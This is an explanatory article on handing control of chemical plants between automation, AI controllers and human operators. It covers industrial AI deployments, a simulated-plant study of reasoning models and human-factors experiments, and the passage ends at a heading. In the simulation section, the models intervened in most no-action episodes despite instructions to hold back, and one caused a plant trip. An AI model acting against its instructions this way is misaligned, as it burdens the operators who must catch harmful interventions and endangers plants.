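# Human oversight of AI-controlled chemical plants: the handoff problem and out-of-the-loop performance

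## What is the handoff problem in an automated chemical plant?

Chemical plants run mostly under automatic control. Software reads the temperatures, pressures, levels and flows and moves the valves, while an operator supervises a process unit from a control room console and can change its settings. When something happens that the software cannot handle, control passes to the operator in what is called a handoff. The handoff problem is that the operator must then act, often quickly, on a process that is behaving oddly and that somebody or something else has been controlling.

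The industry came to the handoff problem through alarms. In 1992 Honeywell, which makes control systems, set up a task force with oil and chemical companies to discuss their alarm problems, and some members argued that these were a symptom of something larger. Bullemer and Reising recount in *Managing Human Reliability* that the larger problem was disturbances the control system could not handle, which operators had to correct themselves. The group called these abnormal situations. A study team then spent five days at each of five plants in 1993 and 1994, and found that most large plants had abnormal situations almost daily, though staff dealt with most of them without much harm. Honeywell's *Training Perspective on Abnormal Situation Management* (1996) estimated that at least $20 billion a year depended on how well the petrochemical industry managed them, but that is a vendor's figure and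 thirty years old.

### The layers of control on a distillation column

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture, such as methanol and water, by boiling point. A heater at the bottom, the reboiler, boils the liquid. The vapour grows richer in methanol as it rises, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid, which collects in a drum. Some of this liquid leaves as product and the rest, the reflux, runs back down the column. Water leaves at the bottom.

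A distillation column needs constant control to stay steady. *Practical Process Control Part 10*, from The Chemical Engineer, explains that whatever enters as feed must leave as product, or liquid will build up or run out. The pressure must also be controlled. Skogestad (2006) notes in *The dos and don'ts of distillation column control* that even with both liquid levels and the pressure steady, the boundary between the methanol-rich and water-rich parts drifts slowly towards one end and eventually spoils a product. He recommends another control loop to hold a temperature inside the column steady, because temperature there is a fair guide to composition.

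These simple feedback loops are the **regulatory control** layer. Each one measures a single variable, compares it with a target value, the setpoint, and moves a valve. In a common type of controller the signal to the valve is

u = b + K·e + I

where e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, K fixes how strongly the controller reacts to that gap, I accumulates past gaps and b is a constant. *OperAItor* (2026), a paper on using software agents to recover from plant faults, gives an example from a simulated column. When the cooling water became 3 K warmer, the pressure loop opened the cooling valve from about 60% to 69%, and the pressure never strayed by more than 0.011 bar. Anyone watching only the pressure would have seen next to nothing.

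A control loop stops working when its valve is fully open or fully closed, which engineers call saturation. In Skogestad's example, 10 moles of vapour rise through a distillation column each second, of which 9.5 return as reflux and 0.5 leave as product. A level controller adjusts the product flow. If the vapour flow drops to 9, perhaps because the steam pressure has fallen, the controller cuts the product flow to zero. But 9.5 moles a second still leave the drum as reflux and only 9 arrive, so the drum eventually runs dry. A temperature loop that adjusts the reflux can prevent this. When the column cools, the loop cuts the reflux, and the level recovers as a side effect.

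**Advanced control** coordinates these loops from above. It is usually model predictive control, which uses a model of the process to work out how all the inputs should move together. On a column, it can adjust the temperature setpoint and the reflux flow, and the regulatory layer carries out these changes within seconds. Many plants put an optimiser above it to choose the most profitable targets. According to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023), machine learning could replace either the predictive controller or the optimiser. The handoff that already exists here would therefore remain under an AI controller.

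Alhazmi (2026) notes in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* that advanced control keeps the plant within its limits only while the controller's model remains valid. According to Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, new feedstock, worn equipment and failing instruments all erode the controller's performance. When this happens, the controller may keep running but give worse instructions.

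**Alarms** are the next layer. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. The alarm itself doesn't correct the problem. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, adds that an alarm must leave time for a defined response before the plant's condition escalates. The layer fails when alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. This is called an alarm flood, commonly counted as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. An older HSE rule, quoted in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, is that a plant's ultimate safety should not rest on an operator's response to a control-system alarm.

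It rests instead on the **safety instrumented system**, independent equipment that shuts down, or trips, the process when a measurement reaches a limit. On the column, it might cut off the steam when the pressure gets too high. The system cannot diagnose a fault or return the column to normal. Alhazmi observes that outside the conditions engineers designed the controls for, automation can usually only raise alarms and trip the plant. The **operator** has to handle anything that needs doing between the alarm and the trip.

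### What the operator does

Routine work in a control room is quiet. *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, a book chapter on operators' tasks, describes a shaded room where people watch diagrams of pipes and valves on their screens and talk in low voices. During routine work, the column's operator checks trends, perhaps makes a small change to a setpoint, and writes up the log.

The work is different during an upset. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause from measurements that may contradict one another, choose a response and carry it out. Bullemer and Reising report that instrument failures were hard to tell from real process upsets. Some disturbances needed a very fast response, while others required the operator to wait for one change to take effect throughout the plant before making the next. Operators said they had no time to think about what steps to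 take or to search for the right display. When their interventions made matters worse, they said it was because they had misread the situation, reacted too slowly, picked the wrong remedy or typed the wrong command.

The operator can intervene at different levels. *Fixed-point Based Hierarchical MPC Control Design For a Cryogenic Refrigerator* (2017) distinguishes imposing a setpoint from taking direct control of an actuator, such as a valve, and this distinction also applies to the column.

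The control loop keeps running when an operator changes a setpoint. If the operator enters a lower temperature, the controller adjusts the steam to reach it. Software usually limits setpoints to a permitted range, but *OperAItor* cautions that a permitted setpoint does not guarantee a safe path to it.

When an operator switches a loop to manual, the operator sets the valve opening and the controller stops correcting it. This is sensible when a loop has begun to cycle, but it also removes the loop's protection. With the cooling valve fixed at 60%, for example, warmer cooling water would raise the pressure until somebody intervened. Loops also depend on each other in ways the screen may not show. In Skogestad's column, an operator who puts the temperature loop in manual also fixes the reflux, and the next fall in steam can then empty the drum.

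Switching back to automatic is easy. The software sets I so that the controller's first output equals the valve position the operator left, which keeps the valve from jumping. No equivalent calculation prepares an operator to take over from the controller.

Shutting down the column stops its feed and heat and brings it to rest. The operator can do this in an orderly sequence, or the safety system can do it abruptly.

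### Four terms, on one column

Suppose the column's condenser slowly fouls over an afternoon. The pressure loop keeps the pressure steady by opening the cooling valve further and further. Once the valve is fully open, the pressure starts to climb.

That moment is the *handoff*, the passing of control from automation to a person. *Takeover* is the person's side of the same event. In this case the loop is still switched on and has given no warning, so the operator may first learn of the handoff from a high-pressure alarm.

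An operator is *out of the loop* if supervising the column without acting on it has made them lose track of its state or lose the skill to control it. An operator who has watched a flat pressure line all afternoon may have lost track of the column but still know how to run it. Another may see at once what has happened but be clumsy with the valves after years of not touching them.

*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening in the process, understanding it and projecting what comes next. After seeing the alarm, the operator would still have to see that the valve is fully open, realise that the condenser has lost capacity, and judge how soon the pressure will reach the trip limit.

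The *degree of automation* is how much of the sensing, analysing, deciding and acting the machine does. It is low if the operator reads a temperature and moves the steam valve by hand, higher if a control loop moves the valve, and higher again if advanced control also sets the target temperature. A column's degree of automation can change within a week, because it may run automatically in normal operation and largely by hand during startup.

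### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why it is hard for an operator to take over from automation. Bainbridge argues that designers who regard the operator as unreliable will try to eliminate the operator, but can automate only what they know how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for any of them. These tasks amount to watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that automation undermines a person's ability to do either.

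She starts with manual skill. In earlier studies, experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced operators made it oscillate around the target. This skill fades without use, so a once expert operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. When the process responds badly, this operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own last action was wrong.

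Operators' knowledge of the process also depends on practice, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

An operator taking over also needs to know the current state of the process. Operators in control keep a mental picture of it, made up less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions already made. This picture takes time to build, and she writes that manual operators may come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who must take over at once has to act without that picture.

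She sees similar problems with monitoring. Citing laboratory work on vigilance, she argues that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer keep their attention on a display that hardly changes. An alarm system must therefore monitor the plant, and someone must then notice when the alarms fail. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as the pressure loop did with the fouled condenser. And if the plant uses a computer because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, checking those decisions as they happen is, in her words, "an impossible task" for that person.

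These problems affect the operator at the worst time, because a takeover usually means that something is wrong with the process. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter load than average. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

The paper argues from other people's studies and some observation of plants, and it does not measure the size of any of these effects. Its claims are more conditional than its reputation suggests. Operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of practice, she says, and a slow process leaves time to think. She cites one cockpit simulator study in which manual control worked better for a single loop, but an autopilot worked better in the complex environment. It takes experiments to show whether people who only monitor do worse when they take over.

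Bainbridge's starting point is also open to challenge, because some of what plants leave to operators may be possible to specify. Alhazmi ran 39 episodes on a simulated chemical plant. Under basic regulatory control, the plant tripped in 15 of them. A large language model, limited to actions that a separate program checked, kept the plant within its limits in all 39. So did conventional control logic that experts had engineered for that plant. A fixed table of rules did equally well, although it rarely identified the cause. This suggests that designers sometimes leave a task to people because nobody has yet done the engineering. The result is weaker evidence about the faults that worried Bainbridge most, because known control logic could recover from all 15 hard episodes, and this may not be true of faults in a real plant.

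### Why not just shut down?

Because takeover is so hard, one alternative is to stop the plant whenever the automation reaches its limit. Bainbridge accepts this where shutdown is simple and cheap, and says it should then be automatic. For failures that develop within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. She says the process should not be built if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

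Many chemical processes are difficult and expensive to stop. A shutdown halts production and puts the plant through changes of state, when accidents are more common. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) cites an industry guideline that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. It also cites a 2010 refining study that found half of all incidents occurred during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The higher risk is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The guideline dates from 1995 and draws on a 1992 survey of large property losses. *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives a much lower share, reporting that three of 38 major incidents the CSB had investigated since 1998 happened while continuous equipment was starting up. However, those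 three killed 22 people, and continuous plants spend very little time starting up.

Startup is dangerous for reasons close to Bainbridge's. AIChE notes that continuous plants start up so seldom that staff may have little experience of the steps. Valves may be in the wrong position, and staff are under pressure to restore production. CSB (2005) adds that many activities happen at once during startup and that people run many of the automatic systems by hand. So a trip spares the operator one difficult takeover but leads, hours or days later, to a long period of manual control.

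A stopped plant is not necessarily safe either. CSB's *Management of Change* describes a site that lost electric power for two hours and then waited ten more for steam. Meanwhile, tarry oil cooled and began to solidify in the piping, and when the steam returned, operators could not inject it by the normal route. At First Chemical in Pascagoula, Mississippi, in 2002, a distillation column had been shut down for five weeks with 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene, a chemical raw material, still inside. Steam leaking through manual valves kept heating the liquid, although staff thought the column was isolated. The liquid eventually decomposed and the column exploded, injuring three workers.

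## How far does AI control chemical plants today?

AI now adjusts valves directly in a few working plants, but each documented case covers only one column or unit of a plant. Elsewhere, AI recommends settings and an operator decides. Automation has mostly left abnormal situations to operators, and the evidence so far on how AI handles them comes from a demonstration at one plant and experiments on a simulated one. Most of what is known about the working plants comes from companies that sell or use the software.

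Executives are more optimistic. Schneider Electric, which sells automation, surveyed 400 of them in 12 countries. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* reports that they rated energy and chemical companies at 3.52 on average on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, automation detects defined abnormal conditions and corrects them within programmed limits. At level 4, it makes some decisions on its own, such as starting a standby pump when another fails. Conventional logic can do both, so the score is weak evidence of AI control. The head of a company that sells software to plants told the same magazine that many of his customers still use paper, binders and walkie-talkies.

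### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The best documented case of AI control is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. It purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. JSR owned the plant until April 2022, when the business became ENEOS Materials.

The liquid level in the column has to stay steady or the product suffers. The column is heated partly by waste heat and partly by steam, which costs money, so the plant wants to use as much waste heat as it can without upsetting the level. Rain or snow can quickly disturb this balance. Plant staff interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* said they had tried and failed to automate the two valves involved, using both ordinary control loops and advanced control. Operators therefore set the valves by hand, about every 15 minutes according to Control Global's *How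 ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

The AI at Yokkaichi took over from human operators rather than from another controller. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said the team chose this column deliberately and did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked well.

**Training.** The controller uses an algorithm called FKDPP (factorial kernel dynamic policy programming), which the control-system maker Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. It learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The software tries valve movements, receives a score for the result and shifts towards the movements that score well. Engineers write the scoring rule, called the reward function, which has to balance conflicting aims. A controller rewarded only for saving steam would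 let the liquid level drift.

The trial and error took place on a simulator that Yokogawa built from the plant's design information (Yokogawa, 2022). Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that learning took about 30 trials. The same magazine has written that FKDPP learns directly from operating data and needs no pre-built model, which does not fit Yokogawa's account. The difference matters for handoffs because a controller that learned on a simulator has been trained only on upsets the simulator can produce.

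Engineers then compared the controller's choices with past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and with live data. They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, they retrained the controller. For the next six months, operators read the recommended valve settings and typed in the ones they accepted. The team connected the AI to the valves only after those six months.

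In a 35-day test from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI ran both valves for 840 hours. Yokogawa reported that the products met their standards and that "basically, no human intervention was required". Sakura said in 2026 that nobody had taken over manually.

In the staff interviews, a member of the production team said that operators called him several times during those 35 days to ask if it was OK to stop the AI. Yokogawa left this out of its press release. The operators were nervous because the AI did things with the valves that they had not thought of. He said they are comfortable with it now.

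Nothing went wrong, but these calls show that operators had apparently met several automation surprises, events in which automation does something its user did not expect or cannot explain. They could stop the AI but were not sure whether they should. They may have hesitated only because this was a test and they did not want to end a record run unnecessarily. Still, they were unsure even after six months in which operators had reviewed the AI's recommendations one by one.

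In March 2023, after the AI controller had run for nearly a year, Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials announced that the plant would officially adopt it. The controller had held the liquid level steady while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over the year. The companies also reported a 40% cut in steam, but trade articles often omit the footnote to this figure. The 40% refers only to the steam the plant had used to maintain the liquid level, which may not be all the steam the column uses. The comparison is also with manual control, so it does not show how the AI would perform against a conventional controller, which no one had managed to build for these valves.

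The companies' evidence of robustness is also somewhat unclear. In 2023 they said the same control model could stay in use after maintenance work had modified the plant. But according to Yokogawa's later case story, a new and more stable version started up in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown. Both can be true if the old version would have worked on the modified plant, but then the new version was in control for most of the year of stable running.

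By 2026 the controller had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, and Sakura said it had had no model-related problems. He was speaking at Yokogawa's user conference, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage of the event. There is also little sign of outside checking in the earlier record. Japan's economy ministry subsidised the test. The two managers who set it up, one from each company, had both sat on the committee that wrote the ministry's guidelines for evaluating the reliability of AI in plants. The project then became one of seven worked examples of such evaluation in the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021). These ties don't make the results wrong, and four years of routine use is decent evidence for them, because a plant would be unlikely to keep a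 controller that spoiled its product.

Fixed rules limit what the AI can do. The control system's alarms and interlocks and the other safety systems remain active, and Sakura said the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Operators can also stop the AI and return to normal operation of the control system. Plant staff said this was one reason they had no worries about the test.

But normal operation of these two valves meant adjusting them by hand. An operator who stops the AI has to take over a job that conventional control could not do, possibly during the rainstorm that prompted the decision. One employee said that a person, unlike the AI, cannot operate two valves at the same time. The operator would also start from valve positions they might never have chosen. In these accounts, neither company reports how often operators have stopped the AI since 2022 or whether they still practise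 the manual task.

The handoff problem is probably mild here. If adjusting the column every 15 minutes was enough before, an operator who takes over has some time to work out what is happening, and a poor takeover may waste steam or product before it endangers anyone. The same arrangement would be harder to justify on a faster or more dangerous process. A Yokogawa consultant told Chemical Processing that a human still has to make sure the AI is not "going haywire", which is close to the checking task that Bainbridge thought people could not do.

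### Fadhili, Ruwais and Marl

Yokogawa's algorithm also runs at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, according to Engineer Live's *AI agency*. Fadhili processes natural gas, but the unit that uses the algorithm works much like part of a chemical plant. It washes acid gases out of the natural gas with an amine solution, then regenerates the solution with steam. Yokogawa trained several AI agents on a simulator, introduced them to one part of the unit at a time and left the interlocks in place.

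Engineer Live reports preliminary savings of 10–15% in amine and steam and about 5% in power. These look like the companies' own figures, with no baseline or test period given. The magazine also reports a "substantial reduction in manual interventions" but gives no number, so operators evidently still step in. It adds that the agents can adapt to scenarios outside their training. Yokogawa is more careful in its own definition of autonomous control AI, claiming this ability only "to a certain extent". A handoff would begin at the limit of that ability, and neither source explains how to tell in advance where the limit is.

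In June 2026, Honeywell announced Experion Cognition, a control-system platform whose AI agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. At that point it had been demonstrated on a real plant but was not yet in routine operation. *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Honeywell's process automation business said it brings autonomous control rooms "into production". However, its use at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, was a live proof of concept. Borouge planned to demonstrate the technology further and then assess whether to extend it.

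Honeywell expects the platform to widen each operator's responsibilities and to let less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. Both could be benefits while the agents work, but if the agents fail, the person who takes over would have more equipment to manage and less experience to draw on.

The Oxeno business of the German chemical company Evonik uses AI models at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. One of them helps run the distillation of 1-butene, another separation of similar hydrocarbons, which takes a lot of energy. Engineers ran more than a million simulations of the process and trained AI models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. The software compares live plant data with these results and recommends on a dashboard how to run the column. Evonik writes that the operator makes the final decision.

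The evidence here is somewhat better than for Fadhili. Evonik's researchers published their method in a journal in October 2026. Chemical Processing reports that they found daily steam use fell by 6% on average after the dashboard was introduced in late 2024, while the product stayed within its specifications. However, the company's own staff made this before-and-after comparison, and other things may have changed at the same time.

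This arrangement involves no handoff because the operator always has control. That may change, since Evonik is developing a way to send the results to the control system automatically. Plants like this often run with a margin to ensure product quality, and the models save energy by finding operating points closer to the specification. The thinner margin would matter more under automatic transfer, because it leaves an operator less time to correct the column before the product goes off-spec.

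Evonik and Siemens are planning more autonomous plants together. They intend to start new functions in what Evonik's digital chief calls "observe/advisory modes" and later let them act within defined safety boundaries, according to Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?*. ENEOS followed the same sequence. Executives in the Schneider survey named upfront cost as the main obstacle to going further, and many also cited the difficulty of connecting AI to old control systems.

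### Reasoning models in a simulated plant

FKDPP took over a routine task. In the August 2026 preprint on abnormal situations, Alhazmi, who works for the chemical company SABIC, tested a reasoning model on something closer to the operator's hardest job. A reasoning model is a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. This one had no special training for the task and received only the kind of information an operator has.

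The plant was the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation that researchers have used since the 1990s to compare control methods. It is based on a real industrial process and has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripping column, with 41 measurements and 12 variables that the controls can adjust. It is unstable without control, and it shuts down automatically if the reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kPa, if the reactor gets too hot or if a vessel gets too full or too empty.

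In one episode, a disturbance changed the composition of a reactant stream, and a reactor-pressure alarm went off 2.9 hours into the run. The software calls the model when a new alarm goes off and for a routine check every two hours, but it allows at most 12 calls in a 48-hour episode.

Before each call, other software turns the measurements into a **state summary**. For every safety limit this includes an estimate of the time left:

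time to limit = (limit − current value) / rate of change

If the reactor's pressure were 2,850 kPa and rising by 50 kPa an hour, for example, it would have three hours before it reached 3,000 kPa. The summary also lists trends over the past four hours, valves that are fully open or closed, and measurements that contradict one another.

The model then gives a diagnosis from a fixed list of twelve, which includes a feed upset, a sticking valve, a sensor fault and "unknown". It can test an idea on a simulator first. Next it proposes one bounded action: moving one of nine setpoints within a set range, switching on one of two ready-made protective functions, running an approved procedure such as a 25% production cut, doing nothing, or ordering a shutdown. It cannot move a valve directly. In this episode it switched on the composition trims, control loops that correct the mix of reactants.

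A separate program, the **validator**, checks the size and range of the proposal. For changes to setpoints or control functions, it also simulates the next six hours with and without the action. It rejects any action that would cause a plant trip that would not otherwise happen, bring a trip forward by more than six minutes, or cut too far into the pressure or temperature margin. The model may revise a rejected proposal once. Accepted actions take effect after three minutes.

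The model later cut production and adjusted the reactor level, and the plant ran for the full 48 hours. Under basic control, the same disturbance tripped the plant at about six hours. The alarm came roughly three hours before that trip, which is a long warning compared with many plant emergencies.

Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise each time, to produce the 39 episodes. Besides the 15 that tripped under basic control, 15 needed no action. The other nine involved a change of product grade that basic control could not deliver, although it kept the plant safe.

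| Controller | Episodes within safety limits, of 39 | Model cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 24 | – |
| Expert-engineered control | 39 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort (main model) | 39 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | $0.07 |

Much of the gap between 24 and 39 comes from how Alhazmi built the comparison. Basic control was a published control scheme with two protective functions switched off. Both the model and the fixed rule table could switch them on, and the rule table did as well as the model. Its rules were generic: cut production when pressure is critical, switch on the protections when alarms persist, and adjust the matching setpoint when a level alarm sounds. Alhazmi accepts that the benefit of reasoning shown here lies in diagnosis, where the model named the right cause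 in all 15 dangerous episodes and the rule table did so in two.

That would help an operator who takes over and needs to know what is wrong. But the scoring was generous, because an episode counted as correct if the model named the cause in any of its calls. Its final diagnosis was correct less often. An operator who gets several different diagnoses has to decide which one to believe.

The dangerous episodes also covered only two kinds of problem. Four of the five dangerous scenarios were versions of the same reactant imbalance, and the fifth was a loss of feed at maximum production. Alhazmi added no sensor or valve faults, so the scenarios did not include the confusing instrument failures that Bullemer and Reising described.

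Across the four model configurations, the models intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that required no action, although their instructions told them to hold back when a disturbance would correct itself. In 41 of those episodes, no trip followed. In the other, GLM-5.2 mistook a passing disturbance for a compound fault, and its corrections drained a vessel until the plant tripped. A person supervising such a system would have to spot the rare harmful intervention among many that are needless but harmless. The main model was also cautious in the dangerous episodes, where it ran one reactant feed about 19% lower than the expert-engineered control did, which reduces production.

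The validator did not prevent GLM-5.2's mistake. It checks one action at a time, and its simulation does not include the true disturbance, so a series of acceptable steps can still add up to a trip. All three trips in the table's model runs happened this way or through a wrong diagnosis, after the validator had passed the actions. With the main model, it rejected only three proposals, and when Alhazmi removed it, the plant still stayed within limits in all 39 episodes. Alhazmi takes this as evidence that the good decisions were the model's own, which seems right. But these runs therefore barely tested the validator, the part plant operators would most want to rely on.

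The model also depended heavily on its summary. In one scenario the plant was supposed to change its product grade from 54 to 40, and in all three runs the main model did nothing. The summary had listed the target and the measured value but not the difference between them. Once Alhazmi added the difference, the model made the change every time. The fix was trivial, but somebody had to notice the failure first, and in a real plant that might happen only during an upset.

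*OperAItor*, another 2026 study, also tested its software agents in simulation. A June 2026 review by Gopaluni and colleagues, which Alhazmi cites, ranks process control as the least mature use of language models in process engineering. Alhazmi has published the code and the benchmark, so other researchers can repeat the runs, add harder faults or include people. Alhazmi's study did not compare the models with human operators. It gave the models nobody to hand over to, and the plant tripped when a model got it wrong.

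## Do people who only monitor a process take over worse, and why?

In laboratory experiments, people who have only been monitoring usually do worse when they have to take over, particularly if the automation had been choosing the actions for them. The evidence is less clear for experienced operators in a realistic control room. Experiments with licensed nuclear operators did not find the expected drop in performance, and researchers disagree about whether those experiments were a fair test. None of this work used a controller that had learned for itself how to act, so it applies to AI control only by analogy.

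### Three ways to lose track of a process

In the earlier example, a column's pressure loop hid a fouling condenser. All afternoon, the screen showed how far the cooling valve was open, but an operator could still have missed the problem for any of three reasons.

The operator's attention may have faded. **Vigilance** is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, and it tends to fall with time. Researchers measure the decline by giving people a long watch with rare signals and recording whether they miss more of them, or respond more slowly, as the watch goes on. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on monitoring came from work of this kind. Vigilance also falls when people watch a screen with no automation behind it, so the decline doesn't depend on trust in automation.

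An operator may also be wide awake but looking elsewhere, because the pressure loop has never caused trouble. Researchers call this overtrust in reliable automation **complacency**. To measure it, they record which displays a person opens or looks at and compare this with how much checking the task requires. They may also let the automation run perfectly for a long time, then make it fail without an alarm. Failing to respond is called an error of omission, and following wrong advice from the automation is called an error of commission.

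Calling operators complacent can be unfair. An operator with dozens of loops to watch is right to spend the least time on those that rarely fail. Missing a failure does not prove that the operator checked too little, so an experimenter needs an independent standard for how much checking was reasonable.

Finally, the operator may have read 85% on the valve without understanding what it meant. Bainbridge argued that people learn a process by acting on it, and that someone who only watches loses this way of learning. Researchers call this a shift from active to **passive processing**. A similar effect appears in memory experiments, where people remember words they came up with better than words they only read.

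Researchers can measure an operator's understanding by freezing a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking questions. Asking how far a valve is open tests perception, asking why it is opening further tests comprehension, and asking when it will be fully open tests projection. The researchers then compare the answers with the true state of the simulated process. The best-known version of this method is the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT).

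An easier method is to ask people afterwards to rate their own awareness, but those who have lost track of a process may not know it. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, object that both methods are static and miss how awareness changes during an accident, and that such methods rely heavily on self-report. The second objection applies more to the ratings than to the frozen-screen test.

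The reasons call for different remedies. An alarm can make up for poor vigilance, and seeing the automation fail in training might reduce complacency. Neither would necessarily help an operator who is looking at the right number but cannot interpret it. Loss of manual skill is a separate problem.

### Endsley and Kiris

Endsley and Kiris tried to tell these explanations apart in a 1995 experiment. Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. The researchers varied how much control participants kept. With no automation, participants decided alone. At intermediate levels, the program recommended an option, acted once the person agreed, or acted unless the person objected. With full automation, it decided and acted by itself. Then the program failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

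After the failure, people who had worked with more automation took longer to decide, and their slower decisions were associated with poorer situation awareness. People who had kept some control showed smaller declines. This result became an argument for intermediate levels of automation, in which the machine does part of the work and the person stays involved.

Participants under full automation still knew the basic facts of the situation but understood less of what those facts meant. If they had stopped paying attention, or trusted the program so much that they stopped looking, they would probably have missed the facts too. Endsley and Kiris therefore concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause.

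That reasoning is sensible, but it applies to a short laboratory session. Vigilance takes time to fall, and complacency grows as automation keeps working without failure. An operator on a night shift, supervising a controller that has run well for four years, has had far more time to lose vigilance and become complacent. The experiment shows that passive processing can do harm even when vigilance loss and complacency are weak, but not how the three compare in a plant.

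Decisions were also slower, which matters more in some processes than in others. A few extra seconds might be harmless on a column that responds over tens of minutes, as long as the decision is right.

### Ten levels of automation

If acting keeps people in the loop, their understanding should decline steadily as the machine does more. Kaber and Endsley tested something close to this with ten levels of automation and published the experiment in 1997. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) appears to describe the same experiment.

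Thirty students worked on a control task in which the situation kept changing while they decided what to do. The researchers divided the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, then assigned each part to the student, the computer or both. This produced ten levels, from manual control to full automation. Occasionally the automation failed without warning and the student had to continue by hand.

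Automation that carried out actions helped while it worked but made recovery worse when it failed. Students recovered worst after levels that let them queue actions for the computer to perform, plausibly because someone who has queued several steps is thinking about a later stage of the task than the current one. When they regain control, they must first work out which steps the computer has completed. Plant operators do something similar when they program a change of product grade and let a sequence run it. If the sequence stops halfway, the plant is in a state that nobody planned to handle by hand.

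Contrary to expectation, comprehension was better at several of the high levels of automation than at lower ones, perhaps because students had more attention for the overall situation when the computer made the decisions. Their better understanding did not lead to better recovery. A person may understand a process well and still be slow to resume control if they have lost their place in the sequence of actions.

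The experiment is limited because the students had only one task. A plant operator has many, so the free attention that may have helped the students' comprehension would often go elsewhere in a control room. Still, the kind of work left to the students seems to have mattered more than the amount, which counts against the idea that each increase in automation makes people understand less.

### Pooling the experiments

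By 2014 there were enough experiments to look for an overall pattern, and Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same kind of task, and the tasks ranged from air traffic control to controlling simulated processes. In this analysis, an automation failure meant a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the machine's work by hand.

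The paper tested a theory called the lumberjack effect, which holds that more automation improves routine work and reduces workload, but makes performance worse when the automation fails. The name comes from the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. Loss of situation awareness is supposed to be part of the cause.

Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the authors worked with rankings. They ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment, ranked the results, and calculated how well the two orders agreed. The measure they used, Kendall's tau, is in its simplest form

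τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation, which gives three pairs of conditions. If performance after a failure gets worse with each increase in automation, all three pairs are in the opposite order and τ = −1. If it improves with each increase, τ = 1. The researchers treated conditions that did not differ significantly as tied, then averaged τ across the experiments.

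| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with more automation | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The gain in routine work is well supported, but the loss after a failure is less certain. Five of the nine experiments found a loss, and the other four found no clear effect or a slight improvement. For situation awareness, five of 11 experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain, including Endsley and Kaber's 1999 study (τ = +0.60).

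The p values come from tests for an effect only in the predicted direction. Such tests are defensible when a theory predicts the direction, but testing for an effect in either direction would roughly double the p values. Neither loss would then be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

The rankings also leave out the size of the effects. An average of −0.34 means that performance after a failure tended to be worse at higher degrees of automation, but the difference could be a two-second delay or a lost aircraft. A designer therefore cannot use these numbers to weigh the everyday gain against the occasional loss.

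### Where the loss sets in

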